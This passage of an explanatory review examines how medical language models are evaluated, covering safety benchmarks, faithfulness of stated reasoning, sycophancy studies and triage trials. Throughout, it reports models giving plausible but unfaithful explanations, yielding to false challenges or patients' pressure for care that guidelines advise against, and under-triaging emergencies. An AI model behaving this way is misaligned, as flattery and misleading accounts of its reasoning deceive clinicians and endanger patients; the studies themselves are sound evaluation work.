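If models with higher exam scores also gave safer advice, the faults described here would matter less for choosing between models. The early version of NOHARM tested this in 31 models, scoring safety, completeness and restraint separately. Safety measured how well a model avoided harm. Completeness was the share of cases in which it recommended every highly appropriate action, and restraint was its tendency to avoid uncertain actions.

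| NOHARM score | Other benchmark | Correlation, *r* | Variance shared, *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 0.61 | 37% |
| Safety | LMArena (users' preferences between replies) | 0.64 | 41% |
| Restraint | MedQA | 0.51 | 26% |

These were the only statistically significant correlations. MedQA scores were not significantly related to safety, and none of the benchmarks was significantly related to completeness. On this evidence, a high exam score does little to predict whether a model will leave out an important test.

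A later revision of the study reported that safety correlated with performance on general and medical benchmarks across the full range of models, but not among the best ones. The current version no longer reports this comparison, so the correlations above may not hold for its newer models and revised scoring.

A weak correlation among the leading models would be hard to interpret, because MedQA can't reliably rank them. Across a wider range of models, one that does very badly on general benchmarks probably gives less safe advice too, which supports using correctness scores to screen out weak models.

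### From potential harm to actual injury

NOHARM's harm rates describe what doctors thought could happen if someone followed a reply as a complete plan. No patient received the advice, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the frequency of injuries in practice. If a reply omits the MRI, a doctor who reads it may order one anyway, and the omission would then harm nobody. The rates also may not apply to routine visits or hospital wards, because the cases were chosen for their clinical significance and came from outpatients whose own doctors had found the cases puzzling.

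The marking may also exaggerate omissions. The grader model that compared replies with the rubrics often counted an action as missing if the reply implied it without stating it. For example, a reply that sends someone to the emergency department for suspected cauda equina syndrome might not mention the MRI that the hospital would certainly do. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78), so this strictness isn't simply a grading error. But agreement on whether a reply states an action doesn't show that the reply needed to state it.

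Other features could make the rates too low. Requiring all three doctors to agree on severe harm excludes some actions that only two considered severe. And because eight language models suggested the possible actions, the rubric might be missing an action that all eight overlooked, which every model could then omit without penalty.

A more general objection is that counting omissions rewards long answers. A model that lists as many tests as it can will rarely miss an important one. Precision is supposed to discourage this, but an uncertain action has a weight of only one third, so it takes 72 of them to equal one severe error. In the cauda equina example, a reply that recommended all three appropriate actions and nine tests of uncertain value would have a precision of 33/36, or 92%, and an F1 of 96%.

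Wu and colleagues tested for this by reducing recall for replies longer than the longest expert reference. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But for this check they prompted the models to write about 200 words, which leaves little room for padding. In the early version, models recommended an average of 5 to 14 actions per case, and those that recommended more did not make significantly fewer harmful errors. So length doesn't explain the existing rankings, but longer lists might still raise the score of a model trained to maximize it.

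Each of the nine extra tests could produce a false alarm, and together they could delay the MRI. The score also leaves out what the tests would cost the patient or the health system, because the doctors who rated the actions were told to consider medical harm to the patient and ignore cost.

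## Does a correct answer show that the model reasoned soundly?

A correctness score also doesn't show why a model chose its answer. Clinicians often use the stated reason to decide whether to trust a recommendation. A shortcut that works for most patients can also fail for an unusual one. For example, a model that has only learned to pair Lyme disease with doxycycline will choose the right drug for most adults but not for a pregnant woman.

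An explanation is unsound if its medical content is wrong, and unfaithful if it doesn't describe what led the model to its answer. An explanation can be sound but unfaithful. For example, a model might reproduce the answer to an exam question from its training data, then generate a textbook justification for it.

### Removing the reasons a model gives

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested faithfulness with six models and 150 MedQA questions, as follows:

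1. A model answered the question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, five in the standard procedure.
2. The researchers deleted the explicit mentions of one concept from the question and asked again.
3. If the answer changed, they counted that concept as having mattered. They then did the same for each of the other concepts.

causal faithfulness score = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts cited

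One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini correctly chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, a feature of DiGeorge syndrome, as the most likely additional finding. It cited the baby's facial features, her heart defect, her mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. Removing the facial features or the mother's substance use did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. The researchers also counted DiGeorge syndrome and the underactive parathyroid gland as having mattered, which gave a score of 3/5, or 0.60.

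Those last two are hard to interpret because DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid are conclusions, not findings in the case. If there was nothing to delete, the model may simply have answered differently the second time.

Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons. Across all questions and models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts mattered. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones.

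### Why removing a good reason may change nothing

Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so a model could use all of them properly and still give the same answer when one is missing. The newborn's heart defect points to DiGeorge syndrome even without her facial features. Lithium is linked to a different heart defect, so a careful doctor might mention the mother's history only to explain why it doesn't determine the diagnosis. Removing that history from the question shouldn't change the answer.

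An example with invented odds shows how much this can affect the score. Suppose a model weighs the evidence perfectly, starts with even odds between the right diagnosis and its closest alternative, and cites every finding.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in favor, each multiplying the odds by 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Findings against, each dividing the odds by 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Odds with all the findings | 625 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
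| Odds without one finding in favor | 125 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Concepts whose removal changes the answer | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

The same reasoning scores 0 on the easy question and 0.67 on the hard one. Removing several concepts at once would be a fairer test, which Bolla and colleagues suggest for future work.

The researchers' own results fit this objection. Scores rose with question difficulty (rank correlation 0.408), and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. They defined difficulty by how many of the models answered correctly, so correct answers came mostly from easy questions, where redundant clues are most likely. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) describes easier exam questions in which the diagnosis is immediately clear and can rule out three or four of the options.

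The answers could also have changed by chance. In a separate part of the study, the researchers asked each question ten times without removing any concepts. The table compares how often a rerun differed from the model's usual answer with how often removing a concept changed the answer.

| Model | Changed on an ordinary rerun | Changed when a concept was removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |
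| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |

If both parts of the study used the same settings, chance could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's changes but few of MedGemma's. Chance would also help explain why wrong answers scored higher. Models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, so their answers would change more often whatever the researchers removed.

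The gap between correct and wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that correct answers rest on worse reasoning. The study shows more convincingly that a clinician can't use a list of "key factors" to identify the facts an answer depends on. The lists also changed from run to run. Their average overlap (shared concepts divided by all distinct concepts on the two lists) was between 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model. For comparison, two lists of five with one concept in common have an overlap of 0.11. Some of the differences may only be in wording, and a case with many clues can support more than one good list. But a clinician who asked GPT-4o-mini twice would usually get the same answer with mostly different reasons.

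Adding a clue avoids the problem of redundancy. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) found in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that models' visible replies often don't mention a misleading statement that steered their answer.

### Unsound reasons for correct answers

Checking whether a reason is medically sound requires comparing it with what a doctor would say. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this for four open models small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. The models answered questions from the Spanish residency exam and gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. A larger model then compared the reasons with doctors' published commentaries on 108 questions.

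Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of the correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease had newly clubbed (swollen) fingertips. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer but rejected pulmonary fibrosis, saying it doesn't usually cause clubbing. In fact, fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. In the commentary, the doctor rejected fibrosis because it wouldn't cause clubbing so suddenly.

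The models were about as confident in correct answers with unsound reasons as in correct answers with sound reasons, so a clinician couldn't use confidence to find the bad explanations.

No doctor checked the grader model, and it made at least one repeated mistake. When an option said that heavy protein loss in the urine was unlikely, models rejected it because such loss is likely. The doctor gave the same reason, but the grader marked it as unsound for three of the four models. The true rates of unsound reasoning are therefore probably somewhat lower. Asking for reasons also affected the answers. Gemma-3-27B scored 77% on these questions when it gave only a letter or number and 62% when it had to explain every option.

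### Changing the options

A model that works through a case should detect when the right answer is missing from the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them, and six models answered both versions.

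| Model | Correct on the original questions | Correct on the altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (96%) | 54 of 68 (79%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns of question and answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. But "None of the other answers" was correct on all 68 altered questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100% regardless of the case described. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), reasoning models chose "none of the above" on about 56% of questions, though it was correct on only 25%, apparently because they treated the questions as trick questions. The same tendency may account for some of the advantage DeepSeek-R1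 and o3-mini had in the medical test.

A much newer model showed the opposite tendency. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 172 rheumatology exam questions, and the model matched the answer key on all but one. The researchers also gave it 70 descriptions of patients, mostly from published reports of rare diseases and their mimics, each with a list of possible diagnoses. In the 18 cases where the list did not include the reference diagnosis, GPT-6 Sol never chose "None of the above" when the researchers added that option.

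Being asked which option was "the most likely diagnosis" may have encouraged the model to name a disease. But a doctor who gives a model a list of suspected diagnoses needs it to recognize when none of them fits, and a near-perfect exam score didn't predict that it would.

Models can also find clues in the wrong options. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers removed the images from image-based questions and replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Every model's accuracy fell, even though the irrelevant options should have made the right answer easier to spot.

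### Rewording the question

Another approach is to change the wording and keep the facts. An answer that rests on the facts should stay the same.

The main difficulty is keeping the facts the same. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write three paraphrases of each question. In the newborn's case, one paraphrase changed the answer from low parathyroid hormone to a chromosome deletion. But the version printed in the paper mentions only "distinct facial features", without the small jaw or cleft palate, so a doctor might reasonably have changed the answer too.

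Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked their paraphrases more carefully. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Software discarded those that didn't clearly mean the same as the original, and a clinician reviewed the rest, which left 1,761 of the 2,000. The researchers also read each answer from the model's probabilities for the options, so the answers couldn't vary by chance between runs.

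Qwen3-8B-Biomedical answered more MedQA questions correctly than LLaMA3.1-8B in the original wording, 72% compared with 66%, but its results changed more often when the questions were reworded. At least one rewording changed whether its answer was correct on 37% of the questions, compared with 26% for LLaMA3.1-8B.

These percentages count a question as unstable if any one of its rewordings, about nine on average, made a difference, so the 26% could result from as few as 3% of the individual rewordings. All 16 models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

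A model that fails this test is responding to something other than the medical facts. Passing is weaker evidence of sound reasoning, since a model that relies on a memorized answer or a crude shortcut can also give the same answer after rewording. NOHARM's case variants, which change the details of a case without changing the right advice, have the same limitation.

### Pressing the model to change its answer

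A sound reasoner should change an answer when given a good reason and keep it when given a bad one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In trials by Ping and colleagues, models abandoned a correct answer after about 7% of false challenges, but endorsed a false claim 2.53% of the time when it was part of the original question.

The rate at which models gave in after a challenge ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Counting both kinds of trial, models gave in about 17% of the time on questions about risk factors and disease prevalence, compared with 2% to 6% on other types of question.

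Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these failures, because the models still gave in to 6.30% of challenges in the half of trials where the researchers put the verified answer in their instructions. Invented sources made the models slightly less likely to give in when challenged, with a rate of 8.69% when the user cited nothing and 5.67% when the user cited several fake sources. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning, and they spent more of it examining the user's claim and evidence when fake sources came in a challenge than when they came with the original question. After a challenge, these two models gave in far more often when they spent much of their reasoning on their own earlier answer. Ping and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

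All five models were open-weight, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the grader. A single challenge is mild pressure, too.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied more pressure by having another model play an emergency patient who kept asking, for ten exchanges, for care that guidelines advise against. The patient wanted a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for new back pain. Each of the 19 models playing the doctor had the relevant guideline in its instructions and went through 75 conversations, for a total of 1,425.

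| Model playing the doctor | Gave in |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% |

The models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. GPT-5 never prescribed the opioids or antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52% of the headache conversations, so even a fairly low average can hide a serious weakness. The patient's tactics made little difference, as fear, persistence and claims about research each succeeded between 35% and 39% of the time. Two physicians who read 95 of the conversations almost always agreed with the graders about whether the model had given in.

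Peng and colleagues queried these models in October 2025, and later versions may behave differently. A perfect score also doesn't prove good judgment, because the right response was always to refuse. A model that refused every request would score as well as one that weighed each patient's symptoms, but it would deny a scan to someone with signs of a brain bleed. In a better test, the patient would sometimes mention a new symptom that justifies the scan.

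A model that gives in when challenged may have reasoned soundly at first, then abandoned its conclusion because training taught it to be agreeable. The result for the patient is the same whether or not the original reasoning was sound.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

Some researchers prefer to grade the reasoning directly. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, propose rating a reply from 1 to 5 in seven areas: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, the handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. For the reasoning process, raters judge whether each step is supported, whether the steps connect, whether any are redundant and whether an important one is missing. Raters separately flag errors that could be dangerous in the particular case.

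Under this rubric, a correct diagnosis with invalid reasoning should get a low mark for reasoning. A reply can also get full credit for reasoning that differs from what the raters expected, if it covers the same decisions. MedGemma's answer about the clubbed fingertips would keep its credit for the diagnosis but lose marks for its claim about pulmonary fibrosis.

Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric, or whether high marks predict better care. Clinicians would also have to write criteria for every case, so the rubric would have some of the same problems as reference answers.

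Another limit is that raters can judge only what the model wrote, so a fluent justification composed after the fact could earn top marks. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of such rubrics, calls faithfulness the clearest gap. It recommends using experiments alongside the rubric to test whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which researchers blank out one step of the written reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changes. Redundancy is a problem here too, because if either of two steps is enough to support the answer, removing one may not change it.

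Testing a model at each stage of a diagnosis avoids relying on its explanation. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study in which 21 models received information about 29 cases in stages, and medical students scored the models' work at each stage. According to Technology Networks, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but they did poorly at earlier steps such as listing the possible diagnoses. Those steps matter because a doctor has to choose tests before seeing the results.

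### When outcomes matter more than explanations

A reasonable objection is that patients need the right treatment, not a faithful account of how someone chose it. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. On this view, doctors should use a model that is reliably right, even if its explanations are poor, rather than one with elegant explanations and worse results.

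The argument is strongest for narrow, repeated tasks with checkable outcomes. Madrid-García and colleagues also tested models that return only a probability for each option, without an explanation. One of these, Jev, gave its answer at least 90% probability on about three quarters of the exam questions, and 98.5% of those answers were correct. If a clinic's work consisted of such questions, that record would be better evidence than any explanation.

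But the record applied only to that kind of question. On the 52 patient descriptions that listed the reference diagnosis, 11 of the 13 answers Jev gave at the same level of confidence were right (84.6%). Thirteen answers are too few for a precise estimate, but Jev's overall accuracy also fell, from more than 90% to 50%. A model's good results on one task are therefore a poor guide to its results on another, even within the same specialty.

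Checking only answers can miss a shortcut that fails for rare patients. If it fails for 1 patient in 100, a test with 100 randomly chosen patients has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of including no such patient, and the results would then show nothing wrong. Removing a clue or changing the answer options can expose the shortcut before it harms a patient.

The argument also holds only if nobody relies on the explanation. A medical student who reads that pulmonary fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing may believe it and could then miss the disease in a later patient.

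## Do people act correctly on answers that test as correct?

In a benchmark, the model receives the whole case and a grader reads the whole reply. A patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply, and act on it. If any of these steps goes wrong, even a model that reasons soundly may not help.

Patients often need to know how urgently to seek care. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, such as a routine appointment for a heart attack. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than necessary, such as an ambulance for a cold.

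### A randomized trial with the public

The best evidence comes from a University of Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. The doctors agreed on the right level of care for each, from five options: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

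Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a level of care, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

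The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If model users named one in a third of cases, those odds would put the control group at about 47%. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

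On their own, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so much of the failure on that question came from the models. For Llama 3, the difference in accuracy between the model alone and the people using it could have been due to chance.

The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario. On average, the rate fell from 95% with the full scenario to 69% in conversations with participants, and then to less than 35% in participants' final answers. More than half of the drop therefore came after the models had named a relevant condition to participants. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because one match was enough and a longer list is more likely to include one, while participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

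### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

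Doctors take a history to learn facts that patients may not volunteer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone in 66 cases. A chatbot that doesn't ask for these facts loses much of the benefit of taking a history.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another case, a model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line to someone in the UK during the same conversation.

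In the most serious example, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. The model could have asked the other participant how the headache began, and the symptoms already described were alarming enough to need urgent care.

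Participants had trouble judging the suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some did better, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread symptoms of a kidney stone.

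### Tests that did not predict the failures

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results by scoring the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Some of these comparisons are weak because the exam had few relevant questions, with only six for tinnitus.

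They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none. When they chose the right level of care ten percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only about two or three points more often. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's.

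Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior authors, concludes in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that standardized tests alone can't establish that these systems are safe for the public. Mahdi compares the testing they need with clinical trials of new drugs.

The participants in the trial weren't ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each, so we can't tell whether real patients would do better or worse. A patient with abdominal pain can press on the sore spot to answer a question about it, but the participants had only the text of the scenario. Real patients may also be more frightened, or take more care.

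### Would newer models do better?

The three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, from August 2026, still relies on the original trial for its evidence about how patients use language models.

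Related studies are more encouraging but don't answer the same question. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Xi (2026), writing for the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarizes a study in which patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately after using a symptom-assessment platform, which may not have been a language model.

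Newer models can still give wrong advice, separately from any mistakes patients make in interpreting it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about respiratory problems, but all three judged some cases to be less urgent than they were.

### Two models with the same score and opposite errors

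A correctness score counts under-triage and over-triage as the same mistake, even though they cause different harms. Under-triage can delay treatment for a serious illness. Over-triage wastes the patient's time and money, causes worry, and adds to crowding in emergency departments.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. It combines 914 cases from five public sources, including patients' Reddit posts, messages to clinics and conversations with chatbots. It uses four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. The reference answers for 247 cases came from the original sources. For the other 667, five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 independently rated each case.

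The main test uses 527 cases whose reference answer is a single level. Twelve models each answered every case five times, and the researchers scored each model's most common answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got almost the same score when asked directly to choose one of the four levels.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness score | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| Cases with the right level | 405 | 401 |
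| Over-triaged | 44 | 96 |
| Under-triaged | 78 | 30 |
| Total harm if both errors are equally bad | 122 | 126 |
| Total harm if under-triage is five times as bad | 434 | 246 |

The last two rows count each over-triaged case as one unit of harm. If *k* is how many times worse an under-triaged case is, GPT-4.1 does more harm when

44 + 78*k* > 96 + 30*k*, or *k* > 1.08

So anyone who considers under-triage even 10% worse than over-triage should prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these cases, despite its slightly lower score. The calculation is crude because it treats all under-triaged cases alike, even though sending a stroke patient home is much worse than telling someone with a harmless rash to skip a routine appointment.

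A low under-triage rate isn't enough either. A program that always answered "go to the emergency department now" would never under-triage anyone. It would also score 50%, because 262 of the 527 cases are emergencies. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 53.3%.

### Asking for a level and having a conversation

Patients don't usually ask a chatbot to choose from four levels of urgency, so Linzmayer and colleagues also had the models reply to the same cases in free text. They then used GPT-4.1 to infer the urgency that each reply conveyed.

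| Model | Format | Right level | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct question | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| | Conversation | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct question | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| | Conversation | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct question | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| | Conversation | 78.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Direct question | 56.2% | 26.8% | 17.1% |
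| | Conversation | 66.8% | 2.3% | 30.9% |

(Another part of the paper gives slightly different conversation figures for Claude Opus 4.7, with 72.7% right and 25.0% under-triaged.)

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on the direct question, but its score dropped more than any other model's in conversation. Five of the twelve models did significantly better in conversation, three did significantly worse, and four showed no significant difference. But all twelve over-triaged less and under-triaged more in conversation. GPT-5.4's score was exactly the same in both formats, but its under-triage doubled in conversation.

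When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, replies often opened with softer advice, such as calling a doctor, and gave the reasons to go to the emergency department only later. Softer advice was often right for minor problems, and conversational replies did better on the two less urgent levels. Emergencies are probably much rarer among everyday health questions than in this benchmark, so conversational replies might score better in ordinary use, but they would still miss more of the cases where a delay is most dangerous.

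These results depend on how the grader read the replies. Two of the researchers labeled 132 replies under the same instructions, and the grader agreed with one 75% of the time and with the other 84%. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the grader was about as consistent as a person. But the instructions were to judge the main recommendation, and whether a patient seeks emergency care may depend on reading far enough to notice the warning about it. Linzmayer and colleagues point out that their check doesn't test how patients would interpret the replies.

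### When doctors disagree about urgency

Linzmayer and colleagues separately analyzed 217 cases on which the physicians disagreed too much for a single reference answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of inter-rater agreement, was only 0.041 for these cases, close to what chance would produce. It was this low partly because the researchers had selected the cases for having ratings that were far apart. Across all 667 cases that the physicians rated, alpha was 0.545.

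The selection rule also has some odd effects. For each pair of doctors, the researchers squared the number of levels between their ratings, and they called a case ambiguous if the average over all pairs was above 0.75. Consider two possible sets of ratings:

- Three doctors say "within 24 to 48 hours" and two say "emergency department now". Six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average is 6 × 1 / 10 = 0.6, and the case counts as consensus.
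- Four doctors say "within 24 to 48 hours" and one says "monitor at home". Four of the ten pairs differ by two levels, so the average is 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6, and the case counts as ambiguous.

Doctors are split more evenly on the first case than on the second. Yet the reference answer would be "within 24 to 48 hours", and a model that agreed with the other two doctors would count as over-triaging.

On the ambiguous cases, no model's answers closely matched the spread of the five physicians' ratings, and a model's five answers usually varied less. This could be overconfidence, but asking one model five times is more like asking one physician five times than asking five physicians. Pooling the answers of three leading models brought the spread closer to the physicians'.

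A model's choice of level may also understate how well it can identify the reasons for a disagreement. Given the physicians' ratings for each ambiguous case, GPT-5.4 described what the decision depended on. An expert physician reviewed 20 of these descriptions and rated them 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with the level GPT-5.4 chose in only 10 of the 20 cases and with the panel's middle rating in only 6.

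### The disputed test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with objective data such as test results and one without. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might bias the advice, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses. The model had to choose one of four triage levels, which AcuityBench later adopted.

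Half of the responses were to cases with only one acceptable level.

| Right level | Responses | Correct | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | Not possible |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | Not possible | 51.6% |

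ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, the finding that attracted the most attention. But the 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack was under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In one asthma case, the model's stated reasoning was that the patient could still speak in full sentences, although the test results pointed to impending respiratory failure.

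After a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these scenarios. Across all six scenarios, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. That figure isn't clearly fairer than the 52% for the original two, since people are more likely to need advice when an emergency is hard to recognize. Six scenarios are too few to estimate a general rate, and the variations on each scenario add little information because most didn't change the answer.

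Over-triage was more common than under-triage, with 119 cases in the table compared with 43. The researchers also found a fault that a triage score would not reflect. When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with them.

OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse Today. The test instructed the model to rely only on the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their tidy, complete cases probably made the task easier than real use.

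In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 60 original cases in four formats. They didn't have access to ChatGPT Health itself.

| Wording of the case | Form of the reply | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
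| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The rewritten cases kept every fact, so the change from 50.0% to 20.8% came only from asking for a letter. In the researchers' earlier experiment with their own asthma case, the effect went the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but the researchers now say this doesn't hold in general.

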